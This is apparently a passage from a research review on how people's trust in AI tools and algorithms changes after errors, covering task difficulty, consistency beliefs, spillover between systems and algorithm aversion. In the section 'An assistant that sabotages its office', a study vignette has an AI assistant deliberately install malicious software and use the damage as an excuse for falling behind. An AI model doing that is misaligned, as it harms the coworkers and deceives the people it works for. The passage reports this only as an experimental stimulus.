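If failures on easy tasks are so damaging, people who see them should also be less willing to pay for the tool. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), with 577 Americans and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched it attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to networks of seven. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

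Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this procedure, people do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth.

Average bids fell as the number of errors rose, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the failed diagrams had no reliable effect. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones (p = 0.161), and this gap did not grow with more errors.

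This result may not contradict Dreyfuss and Raux. In their mathematics experiment, a failure on an easy problem lowered the estimated chance of success by about five percentage points more than a failure on a hard one did. With a 50-cent reward, that difference is worth 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues found a gap of one or two cents, but they had planned their experiment to detect differences of about five cents, so they could not have ruled out a gap of 2.5 cents.

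The design may also have reduced the effect of failures on easy tasks. Because all the errors fell at one end of the range and participants saw a summary of the results, they could work out where the tool failed. Someone who noticed that it failed on simple diagrams but handled complex ones could bid less for help with simple diagrams and more for help with complex ones, and their average bid would barely change. A person who sees ChatGPT fail a single arithmetic problem has no such pattern to use.

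Anthis and colleagues distinguish whether a tool's strengths match what people expected (*alignment*) from whether people can tell what those strengths are (*clarity*). A calculator, unlike a human, is superb at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but everyone knows what it can do and relies on it without worry. They suggest that an odd pattern of errors puts people off mainly when they can't make sense of it. They propose testing this by making errors depend on something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in the labels, or by making errors occur at random.

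People who regularly follow news about AI may also have learned to expect it to fail at simple things. Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five errors on easy tasks than after five on hard ones, while the others did not. This finding is exploratory, so it needs a fresh test.

Another possibility is that easy errors change opinions without changing what people pay. Participants rated whether AI makes them more productive before and after the experiment, and their ratings fell more after easy errors than after hard ones (p = 0.036). The difference was small, and the questions were about AI in general, not the diagram tool. In the parenting study, however, unreasonable errors affected both people's beliefs and their choice of link.

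### The expectation that machines are consistent

Task difficulty is one reason people might draw broad conclusions from a single error. Another is that they may think a machine performs the same way every day. When a good employee hands in a bad report, the boss may blame a poor night's sleep. If a program produces the same report, the boss can't explain it that way and may assume that all its reports will be this bad.

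In six studies summarized in EASP's conference program, Schulman, Bigman and Ferguson (2026) found that, on a range of tasks, people expected an AI's performance to vary less than a human's. When an AI and a human showed the same change in performance, people revised their impression of the AI more. This difference disappeared in the last study, where the researchers gave people the same information about how much each one varied.

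A standard formula for combining an expectation with a new result shows how this works. It uses two variances, which measure spread. The *prior variance* reflects how unsure someone is about a worker's true average, and the *noise variance* reflects how much single results scatter around that average:

change in estimate = surprise × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance)

Suppose a manager is equally unsure about a new employee and a new AI system, with a prior variance of 100 for each. The manager expects the employee's results to scatter widely, with a noise variance of 400, and the AI's to scatter less, with a noise variance of 100. Each then scores 30 points below expectation:

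- employee: 30 × 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 6 points lower
- AI: 30 × 100 ÷ (100 + 100) = 15 points lower

The manager has no grudge against machines and has made no mistake in the arithmetic. The whole difference comes from the belief about consistency.

The formula gives equal weight to good and bad surprises, so a score 30 points above expectation would raise the estimates by the same 6 and 15 points. Schulman and colleagues found a similar symmetry, with people revising their view of the AI more after both improvements and declines. The larger revisions after improvements are hard to explain if people simply hold machines to a harsher standard.

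It also means that a good result can reverse part of the drop. If the employee and the AI both return to the level the manager first expected, the estimate rises by 1 point for the employee and 5 points for the AI. The estimate for the AI is still 10 points below where it started, compared with 5 for the employee, and it can recover this way only if the manager keeps using the AI.

Whether the belief about consistency is correct depends on the machine and on what "consistent" means. An ordinary calculator gives the same answer every time. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), by the economist Joshua Gans, describes how a language model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. If the AI's results in the example varied as much as the employee's, the manager should have lowered the estimate by 6 points instead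 of 15.

People may overreact to one error because they assume that what is hard for humans is hard for the system (human projection), because they misjudge how much its results vary (variance beliefs), or both. If human projection is the cause, it should help to tell people which tasks the system often gets wrong, whereas if variance beliefs are the cause, people need to know how much its results vary. An experiment could give groups the first piece of information, the second, both or neither before showing them the same failure.

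### From one answer to other questions

The restaurant owner had to decide how much a failure on one kind of work should affect trust in the system on another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people making this kind of judgment. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard sets of test questions for language models, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles.

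When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not revise their estimates. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, is unlikely to change anyone's view of whether the model can do basic arithmetic. So the researchers trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used it to choose more of those pairs.

The trained model predicted that people would revise their estimates 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. These figures don't measure how much the estimates would change. People could be judging AI fairly and still revise more often after a wrong answer. If they expect an AI to be right most of the time, as people did with ChatGPT's mathematics, a wrong answer gives them more information than a right one.

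Some of the predictions resemble human projection. A wrong answer to a basic question about color should make people doubt that the model can answer a complex chemistry question, but a correct answer should hardly change their expectations. People also seem to group questions by subject, so an error in chemistry affects what they expect on metabolism.

Vafa and colleagues mainly study what happens when people use such guesses to choose a model's tasks. They imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may assume it can do all of mathematics and give it single-variable problems, which it will get wrong. The first model would then have the better record, because the user trusts it only with arithmetic.

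In that situation, an error would be useful. If the user saw the second model fail one single-variable problem and stopped giving it such problems, its record would improve. But a user who generalizes too far from successes may do the same with failures, and give up on the model's arithmetic and multivariable calculus as well.

The researchers also compared eight models, all now old, with their own predictions of what people would expect. GPT-4 matched those expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally. When wrong answers counted far more than right ones, it came last, and the researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The evidence is thin, since GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392, on 500 pairs of questions.

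### How far people revise their estimates

Some evidence, however, suggests that people don't overreact to AI errors. In the diagram experiment, one group saw the tool make one error in ten attempts, and another saw it make five. If people had expected the same success rates for themselves, 90 and 50 percent, the two groups' bids should have differed by 20 cents, but they differed by only 6. Caution about writing their own instructions for the tool may explain part of this.

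Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, directly measured the size of each revision. Their 240 participants used one simulated assistant for ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30 percent for grammar, 60 percent for travel and 90 percent for pictures. In every round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

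To judge whether people revised too much or too little, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held the initial estimate. They asked what the person would believe if the AI's next answer were correct, and what if it were wrong. From the replies they worked out how many past answers the person's opinion was worth. Someone who thinks the AI is 80 percent accurate and holds this opinion as firmly as if it rested on ten answers should react to one error like this:

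change = (0 − 0.80) ÷ (10 + 1) = −0.073

The estimate should fall by about 7 points, to 73 percent. On average, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula required. They underreacted to successes as well as failures.

The true figure may be somewhat higher than half, because people answer hypothetical questions imprecisely, which makes their real revisions look less closely related to the benchmark than they are. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that people always make too much of an AI's mistakes. It does not contradict Schulman and colleagues, who compared revisions about AI with revisions about humans, because people could react more to an AI's error than to a person's and still react less than the evidence warrants.

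Opinions of the assistant also carried over from one task to the next. A person who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher than someone else's began the next task about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, because the tasks were unrelated and the assistant's accuracy differed between them. That seems too strict, because it was the same assistant in each task, and poor grammar checking is at least weak evidence that whoever built it did a poor job elsewhere. The carryover is also a little surprising given Vafa and colleagues' finding that most answers don't affect expectations about unrelated questions. But Vafa's participants saw one answer from a model they never used, while Biswas's participants had just spent ten rounds with the assistant.

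Participants were more likely to let the AI answer when they thought it was accurate. A bad experience with grammar could therefore lead someone to turn down its help with pictures, where it was right nine times out of ten.

None of these studies looked closely at an error so obvious that the user feels sure the machine is wrong. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) offers suggestive evidence from an experiment in which people received recommendations from an AI. The researchers picked out rounds in which someone was at least 90 percent sure of an answer, the AI contradicted it, and the person barely changed their estimate. On the next task, these people changed their estimate in response to the AI's recommendation 10.7 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent in other cases.

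Participants may have stopped listening to the AI because they thought it had made a mistake. But people who rarely change their minds are also the most likely to produce such rounds, and the pattern was mixed once the researchers controlled for this. The AI may also have been right in those rounds, as confident users can think less of a system because of their own error.

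## How one system's failure affects judgments of others

In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people carried their opinion of an assistant from one task to the next, which made some sense because it was the same assistant. But a failure can also lower people's opinion of AI systems that had no part in it. Because of this *generalization across systems*, a careful company could lose customers when another company releases a bad product.

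### Wrong benefits in one state, doubts in another

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. Several of the studies used real news about government benefits. In one, participants read about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They rated how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for Kentucky would be to get disability benefits wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

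Four of the studies gave these averages:

| What went wrong | Participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security benefits | 300 people, matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Fraud checks | 202 people trained or working in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |

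The gaps are modest, between 0.34 and 0.55 standard deviations, but consistent. Knowing about technology didn't seem to reduce them. The gap was about as large among the technology workers as in the other groups, and in the unemployment study it didn't vary with participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms. But it did vary with discomfort with technology. In a further study, the gap was reliable only among people whose discomfort score was above 3.17 out of 5, a threshold a little below the average of 3.41.

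These comparisons lack a baseline rating from people who hadn't read about a failure. Participants might already have thought that algorithms were worse at calculating benefits before they heard about Arkansas. In some of the studies, Longoni and colleagues tried to give everyone the same starting point by telling them that between 35 and 40 percent of such calculations are wrong. But that figure covers all calculations, so participants could still assume that algorithms make more than their share of the errors.

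### Why other algorithms seem likely to fail too

Longoni and colleagues think the gap arises because AI systems seem more alike than people do. They base this on *out-group homogeneity*, the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own group. In a preliminary survey, 300 people rated how much they belonged to the same group as various algorithms and human officials. The algorithms averaged 1.86 out of 7 and the humans 5.34, which is unsurprising. People might also see algorithms as alike for a simpler reason, such as that software comes in identical copies. The similarity explanation can therefore be right even if group psychology has little to do with it.

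In the unemployment study, participants rated how similar the algorithms (or people) doing this work across the country were to each other. Algorithms scored 5.60 and people 4.46. The researchers then split the gap in expected failure into a part that ran through perceived similarity and a remainder:

total gap (0.67) = gap through perceived similarity (0.48) + remaining gap (0.19)

The remainder was not reliably different from zero. The study also tested whether people attribute a human's error to circumstances, such as a bad day, but an algorithm's error to the algorithm itself. Participants did see the algorithm's decision as more internally caused, but this explained none of the gap. The split is still weak evidence that perceived similarity caused the gap, because participants rated similarity after predicting the second failure. Someone who has just predicted that the Arkansas algorithm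 will probably fail like the one in Michigan has a reason to call the two similar.

The next study is more convincing because the researchers changed how similar the systems seemed. Some of the 403 participants read a note saying that different states hire different contractors to train their algorithms, so the algorithms have very little in common. Without the note, the average rating was 5.28 for another algorithm and 4.39 for another person. With the note, the averages were 4.64 for the algorithm and 4.45 for the person, and the difference was no longer reliable.

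This result also partly makes up for the missing baseline. The note did not mention accuracy, so it should have had no effect if participants simply thought that algorithms were bad at the job. At least 0.64 points of the rating therefore seem to have come from the news about Michigan. However, the note also said that it would be hard to group the algorithms together at all, which comes close to telling participants what to conclude. A newspaper sentence mentioning different suppliers might have a much smaller effect.

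Human supervision also removed the gap. In a study of disability benefits, the rating was 5.39 for another algorithm, 4.60 for another person and 4.30 for an algorithm whose calculations a person would check before deciding. Longoni and colleagues suggest that a human in the process stops people from treating the system as an outsider. But people could expect a supervisor to catch mistakes regardless of how similar they think algorithms are, so this result is weak evidence about perceived similarity.

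### Whether people would still apply

Three more studies asked whether people would use a public service after reading about a failure elsewhere. Participants imagined needing the service and learning that their own state used an algorithm (or a person) to run it. The answers went from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely), so a higher number means more reluctance:

| Service | Algorithm | Person |
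|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Cash assistance for families, rated by parents | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Help with consumer complaints | 4.36 | 3.56 |

The parents' answers are the most worrying, because they moved from fairly willing to almost exactly undecided about money their families would need. However, the expectation that the second system would fail accounted for only 24 to 30 percent of the gap in each study. Many participants may have disliked having an algorithm decide, whatever had happened in another state. They were also only imagining that they needed the money, and a parent who can't pay the rent may apply anyway.

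Evidence from people who had used the algorithms would be stronger. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which people used several algorithms for forecasts and sorting tasks. After one algorithm performed poorly, people were less willing to use the others, even though these were unrelated to it. Richardson and colleagues attribute this "one bad apple" effect to a loss of confidence in what people and AI can achieve together. This cause differs from perceived similarity, since a person could lose confidence in working with algorithms without thinking that they are all the same.

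### An assistant that sabotages its office

A miscalculated benefit is a competence failure. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether suspicion also spreads after a deliberate norm violation. In their story, an office assistant installs malicious software on company computers to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Its coworkers can't do their jobs, and many get scolded for poor performance. The study also has a neutral version, a baseline the benefits studies lacked, in which the assistant installs ordinary software by the normal procedure and nothing goes wrong.

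Participants rated the assistant and its group from 1 to 7 on negative moral agency, positive moral agency and moral concern. The researchers use "negative moral agency" to mean how likely someone is to behave badly, such as by doing something illegal against orders, and "positive moral agency" to mean how likely they are to behave well, such as by saving a person in danger. Neither measures the capacity to plan and control one's actions. Moral concern includes, for example, whether the assistant deserves respectful treatment.

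In the first experiment, 720 people read about an unnamed assistant, either a chatbot or a human, and then rated chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, which earlier participants had found about halfway between a human name like Jordan and a machine name like XZ103. These participants rated all AIs and all humans. The table shows how much more wrongdoing people expected after the sabotage than after the neutral act, and the last column divides the group's rise by the assistant's:

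| Assistant and group | Rise for the assistant | Rise for the group | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed chatbot, chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 63% |
| Unnamed human, human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 31% |
| Ezal the AI, all AIs | 2.79 | 1.10 | 39% |
| Ezal the human, all humans | 2.88 | 0.10 | 3% |

One act of sabotage by a named AI made people more suspicious of AIs in general, but the same act by a named human did not measurably affect their view of humanity. Moral concern for all AIs also fell, from 4.28 to 3.65, while the drop for all humans, from 6.59 to 6.34, was not reliable. In the first experiment, suspicion spread to both groups of assistants. The rise was larger for chatbots, but not reliably so (p = 0.07).

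People judged Ezal the AI less harshly than Ezal the human. After the sabotage, they expected less further wrongdoing from the AI (5.17, compared with 5.58 for the human). Their expectations of good behavior fell by 1.55 points for the AI and 2.27 for the human, and their moral concern fell by 1.25 points for the AI and 1.69 for the human. Manoli and colleagues write that people judged the chatbot more harshly than the human in the first experiment, but their published averages show the reverse (4.53 against 5.30). People therefore seem to have judged the human more harshly in both experiments. This fits Stuart and Kneer's finding that people blamed a robot somewhat less than a person for the same pollution.

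"Double standard" is also a slightly misleading name for the result, because even after reading about the sabotage, people expected less wrongdoing from AIs in general (3.61) than from humans in general (4.15). They started with a better opinion of AIs than of humans and changed it more readily.

The story may have puzzled some readers, since wanting an excuse to fall behind is an odd motive for a chatbot. In the two experiments, the researchers excluded about 18 percent of recruits, mainly for misidentifying whether the assistant was a human or an AI. The remaining participants were probably more attentive than the average person reading the news.

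### Similarity, familiarity and learning

Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans, but they did not test this. They also suggest that people have too little experience of AIs to hold firm moral views about them. A simple model shows why these two explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose that people think of an AI's behavior as the average for all AIs plus something particular to that system. When they change their mind about the one system, part of the change should pass to the group:

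share passed on = uncertainty about the group average ÷ (uncertainty about the group average + variation among members)

Both quantities are variances. If the uncertainty is 100 and the variation is 150, 40 percent of the change carries over to the group, which is close to the figure for Ezal the AI. The 3 percent found for humans could result if the variation among members were 3,200, which is the similarity explanation. It could also result if the variation stayed at 150 and the uncertainty fell to 5, because 5 ÷ (5 + 150) is also about 3 percent. Most people have known hundreds of other humans, so they learn almost nothing about humans in general from one more dishonest assistant.

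The contractor note shows that similarity matters, at least for doubts about competence. None of these studies varied how well participants knew the group. Longoni and colleagues measured knowledge of AI, but acknowledge that their test did not cover everyday experience with it. If familiarity matters, generalization should weaken as people use more systems and learn how those systems normally behave. Only 21 percent of participants in the second sabotage experiment used AI or robots at work.

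In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report four experiments, each in a different setting, in which an AI's error affected people's view of other AI systems more than a comparable human error affected their view of other people. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors.

Those beliefs easily explain why people would expect the same system to fail again, but it is less clear why they would expect a different system to fail. People may think that all AI systems are equally rigid, in which case the explanation still depends on perceived similarity. Or they may expect a benefits officer in Kentucky, but not an algorithm, to hear about the scandal in Arkansas and check the figures more carefully. This second explanation would be an alternative to perceived similarity, because it would hold even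 if people thought the two algorithms had little else in common.

The existing evidence favors the similarity explanation over the learning one. The contractor note contained no information about whether the algorithms could learn or adapt, but it still removed the gap. Human supervision fits either account, because a supervisor can supply the flexibility that people think the algorithm lacks. Longoni and colleagues also cite work by Berger and colleagues (2021), which found that people who see an adviser give bad advice usually turn away from an algorithm more than from a human, unless the algorithm can learn. That supports Dai and colleagues' account of why people give up on a system that has failed, but it does not show why they would doubt its competitors. The belief that a machine performs consistently does not explain that doubt either, since it concerns how much one system's results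 vary.

To separate the two causes, researchers could tell some participants that the second system comes from a different developer, and others that its developer corrects it whenever a similar system fails. Both messages could reduce doubt about the second system, but if similarity is the whole explanation, the corrections message should do so only as far as it makes the systems seem different. Researchers could also give the corrections message to a group that hasn't read about a failure, to see whether it makes any AI sound better.

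### Doubts about competence and moral suspicion

The benefits studies and the sabotage experiments differ in which judgments spread to other systems, as well as in why they spread. Longoni and colleagues mostly asked whether another algorithm would make the same kind of mistake in the same kind of work. Manoli and colleagues asked about six areas of morality, including harm, cheating and betrayal, and the average rating across them rose after one incident with office computers. Moral suspicion therefore seems to extend to more kinds of behavior, although this may only be because the researchers asked about more kinds.

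The results for humans also differed. An algorithm's mistakes raised more doubt about other algorithms than a benefits officer's mistakes raised about other officers, but a human assistant's sabotage affected judgments of other human assistants about as much as a chatbot's sabotage affected judgments of other chatbots. Manoli and colleagues suggest that personal assistants are a narrow group whose members seem alike. But people who calculate unemployment benefits are surely an even narrower group, so that can't be the whole reason. People may generalize more readily from dishonesty than from incompetence when judging others in the same job. The questions were also different, since one set of participants judged a single other official and the other judged a whole occupation.

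The stories do not separate the two kinds of failure cleanly either. One article about benefits described people going hungry and into debt, which may have morally outraged some readers even though the failure was officially a miscalculation. None of these studies measured both kinds of doubt. It would help to run a version in which the assistant installs the malicious software by accident and participants then rate other AIs on both competence and morals. People who think one AI is malicious might not think other AIs are less capable, just as Kevin's cheating at Battleship did not make it seem less intelligent.

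### Brand names and shared models

Ezal's separate name did not prevent suspicion from spreading to all AIs, but it may have limited the spread. The share passed on was 39 percent for Ezal and 63 percent for the unnamed chatbot. However, the two experiments also differed in how broad a group participants rated and in whether they rated humans and AIs together, so the name may have had nothing to do with the difference.

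In *Meet My Sidekick!*, Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of a robot. In the first, a character named "Ping" spoke from the head and another named "Pong" spoke from the wrist in a higher voice, and each appeared to control its own part of the body. In the second, Ping and Pong shared control of the whole robot. The third had only one character. The arm then dropped a block off the table and swept away a pattern that the participant was helping to build. People who met the first version could tell which character controlled which part and assign blame for the failures accordingly.

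The experiment was small, with 12 people in each version, and participants who blamed Pong may still have lost some confidence in Ping. Ping and Pong also had separate voices, speakers and movements as well as separate names. Still, the participants saw a single machine. If people can treat its head and arm as different agents, they may well treat two chatbots as unrelated when both run on the same model under different names.

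Longoni and colleagues had 299 people read about wrong unemployment calculations by an algorithm, a person or a brand, and then judge another of the same kind. The average rating was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Participants in the brand group mostly assumed that people had made the decisions. The results suggest that people generalize a failure more when a story attributes it to AI than when it attributes it to a company. However, no group read about a named company's algorithm, and news stories about AI failures usually name both the company and its AI.

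Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, argue that a scandal spreads from one company to another under two conditions. The first company must bring the second to mind, for instance because they are in the same industry, and the scandal must seem to reveal a problem with the whole category. The first condition is easier to meet when a company advertises itself as driven by AI. In one of their examples, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, injured a pedestrian, which led to wider distrust of self-driving cars. But they chose their cases to illustrate how crises spread, so the cases can't show how often a scandal stays with the company that caused it.

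Longoni and colleagues describe another case. Best Buy, an American electronics chain, hired a firm whose algorithm wrongly stopped many customers from returning products. The lawsuit that followed named both Best Buy and other companies that had automated their refunds. Longoni and colleagues do not say whether those companies used the same algorithm. If they did, the case would look less like guilt by association.

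Wang and Laufer advise companies caught up in another firm's technical failure to explain how their own technology differs. The contractor note supports this advice, though the note worked on readers who had no reason to doubt it. A company that licenses the same model as the other firm could not honestly claim that its model is different.

None of these experiments tested the effect of telling people that two products share a model. If learning that systems differ reduces generalization, learning that they share a model should increase it. The increase may be small, though, because most people seem to assume that AI systems are much alike until someone tells them otherwise. In a check on the contractor note, people who had not read the note rated the algorithms' similarity at 5.34 out of 7, compared with 2.63 among those who had.

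## What happens to trust and use after a failure

Someone who thinks less of a system after it fails may still choose to use it again, because the alternative may be worse or the next mistake may be easy to catch. The best-known research on this choice dates from 2015, before ChatGPT, and concerns a statistical model that made mediocre forecasts.

### Giving up on a better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five studies in which people bet on forecasts. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read about real applicants and predicted, as a percentile, how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model built from past students' records made the same predictions.

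One group made 15 forecasts and learned the right answer after each. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth saw none. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants. The bonus paid a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the right answer.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, but seeing their own results did not reliably make them less likely to bet on their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people chose between the model and another participant, and when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. The researchers call this reluctance *algorithm aversion*.

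The participants did not start out averse to algorithms. Those who had seen no forecasts were more confident in the model than in the human. The table compares them with people who saw only the forecaster in question, on a scale from 1 (no confidence) to 5 (a lot):

| Study | Model, unseen | Model, seen | Human, unseen | Human, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, model or oneself | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
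| Airline passengers, model or oneself | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Airline passengers, larger repeat | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Students, model or another person | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

Confidence in the model fell further than confidence in the human each time, though sometimes only slightly. In the last study, where people judged a stranger's forecasts, confidence fell by 0.32 points for the human and 0.44 for the model. Some of the original contrast may therefore come from people judging their own forecasts leniently.

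Some of the loss of confidence in the model was justified. In the first study, its forecasts missed by an average of 23 percentiles. That is only slightly better than guessing 50 every time, which would miss by an average of 25 if students' percentiles were spread evenly from 0 to 100. Betting on the model earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10. Participants were still wrong to prefer their own forecasts, which missed by about 27 percentiles and earned $1.38. Their mistake was clearer in the airline studies, where the model's errors were about half the size of theirs.

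Dietvorst and colleagues also report that people avoided the model even after seeing it beat the human. This held in three of the four studies that tested it, but the difference was not reliable in the first airline study (p = 0.111). The effect was clear in the larger repeat, with 1,036 people, which they ran because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

Participants in these studies saw 10 or 15 forecasts, nearly all of them somewhat wrong, so the results don't show what a single mistake does to trust in a machine, though they are often cited for that. Participants also rated their confidence after placing their bets, so some may have chosen ratings that justified the bet.

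Later experiments suggest that the kind of mistake matters more than whether a machine made it. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman define a blatant mistake in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* as one that even people with little expertise confidently recognize. In an estimation task and in a reasoning task with a language model, such mistakes deterred people more than equally wrong answers that were harder to spot. People reacted in much the same way to another person who had made a blatant mistake. Blatant mistakes also seemed to contribute to algorithm aversion in the researchers' replication of an influential earlier study.

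This fits the parenting-chatbot experiment, where absurd misunderstandings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot more than reasonable ones did. It also suggests a more ordinary explanation for algorithm aversion, which is that people judge any forecaster by the errors they can recognize. An algorithm would then lose more trust than a person if its errors were easier to recognize, even if they were smaller on average.

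### Errors, choices and timing

A wrong forecast is a competence failure. Kox and colleagues compared this kind of failure with a deliberate risk in a simulated military mission, where a partner led participants into a hazard. They repeatedly measured how participants perceived the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity.

All three ratings recovered when the partner explained that it had failed to detect the threat, but only its perceived ability recovered when it explained that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The researchers found no difference between the robot and the virtual human.

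The second result makes sense if participants were predicting what the partner would do next. A partner that knowingly took the risk has good enough sensors, but it puts speed above its teammate's safety and will presumably do so again. It is less obvious why admitting to a missed threat should restore confidence in the partner's ability. Perhaps participants had imagined something worse, or were relieved that the partner knew what had gone wrong.

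Other experiments do find that people judge humans and robots differently. Kox and colleagues cite one in which people judged a robot more harshly than a human for a lapse of ability but less harshly for a lapse of integrity or benevolence. The robots in such studies often act selfishly, for instance by pursuing money, which is an odd motive for a robot. The risky route is more realistic because a designer could well program a machine to put the mission first.

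The timing of an error can matter as well. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people reviewed 14 images with the help of an AI classifier. Some played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children on social media. For most participants, the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or somewhere in between. The rest saw no error. A separate group of 117 people had judged which false alarms would be severe.

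Freel and colleagues conclude that trust depended on when the error occurred and how severe it was, as well as on accuracy. Even subtle changes in the order of results could influence people, especially when the stakes were low. The researchers warn that a designer could exploit this by arranging for a session to end well.

The position of a classifier's one error in 14 answers should make no difference if its accuracy never changes, but a user may not know that it never changes. An error at the end could mean that the system has started to go wrong, while an error at the start followed by 13 correct answers looks more like a problem that has passed. Participants rated their trust only once, after the last image, so people who saw the late error also had it fresh in their minds. The 16 groups averaged about 23 people each, too few to detect small differences between combinations. Earlier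 robot experiments also produced conflicting results about timing. Freel and colleagues describe one in which failures at the end did the most damage and another in which severe errors at the beginning did.

Other errors reduce trust only a little because people do not accept that they are errors. In *Navigating AI Fallibility* (2024), Wang, Anyi and colleagues told students that an AI had inferred their personalities from a short self-introduction. The researchers had written the descriptions themselves, and for half of the 20 students they interviewed, the descriptions contradicted the students' own answers to a personality test. Some students trusted the false descriptions anyway, and others justified or forgave them. Students variously explained the AI as working like a machine, a human or magic. In a survey experiment with 198 students, the change in trust after a false description depended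 on how much the students knew about AI.

People easily make this kind of mistake about personality. A shy person who is told they are outgoing can usually remember a party where they talked to everyone, but a forecast printed next to the right answer leaves little room for interpretation.

### When the machine seems more human

Companies often give machines faces and voices to make them more appealing. *Trust Me If You Can* (Mücksch, Papen and colleagues, 2026) tested a "digital human", an AI agent with a highly humanlike design, against an ordinary point-and-click interface. People trusted the digital human more when neither made errors, but errors reduced trust in the digital human more than in the interface. The researchers suggest that building trust is a social process and that the digital human had failed at it.

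They advise companies to use digital humans only if the digital humans work flawlessly, which goes further than this result supports. If trust in the digital human starts higher, it can fall further and still end up level with or above trust in the interface. Supporting the advice would require comparing trust in the two after both have failed.

The result also seems to conflict with earlier work reviewed by Kox and colleagues, in which trust fell more steeply after failures by more machine-like agents. The usual explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so errors disappoint them more. Expectations could explain both findings if people expect accuracy from a plain machine and social skill from a humanlike one. Trust would then fall more after an error that breaks the stronger expectation, so a wrong calculation might reduce trust most in a plain calculator, and a rude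 interruption might reduce it most in a digital human.

In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this difference in the brain. Participants talked and made decisions face to face with the robot Pepper, which sometimes gave sensible advice and sometimes broke the rules of cooperation. For some participants it gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and for others it kept still. The researchers recorded brain activity with a sensor worn on the forehead and measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva. They also tracked how much participants said they trusted the robot and how much it influenced their decisions.

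Errors reduced trust and influence. When the expressive robot erred, activity rose in two regions at the front of participants' brains, one of which helps people work out what others intend. Oxytocin also rose, and people with more of it trusted the robot less. This is surprising because many people know oxytocin as a bonding hormone, but the researchers suggest that here it reflected vigilance.

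Four of the researchers described the work for a general audience under the headline *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*. The article makes a more careful claim than its headline. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) write that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains processed the errors. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* adds that reported trust fell for both versions, but that the loss of trust affected people's behavior only with the expressive robot. These accounts can both be true if both robots lost influence, but loss of trust predicted who stopped taking the robot's advice only when the robot was expressive.

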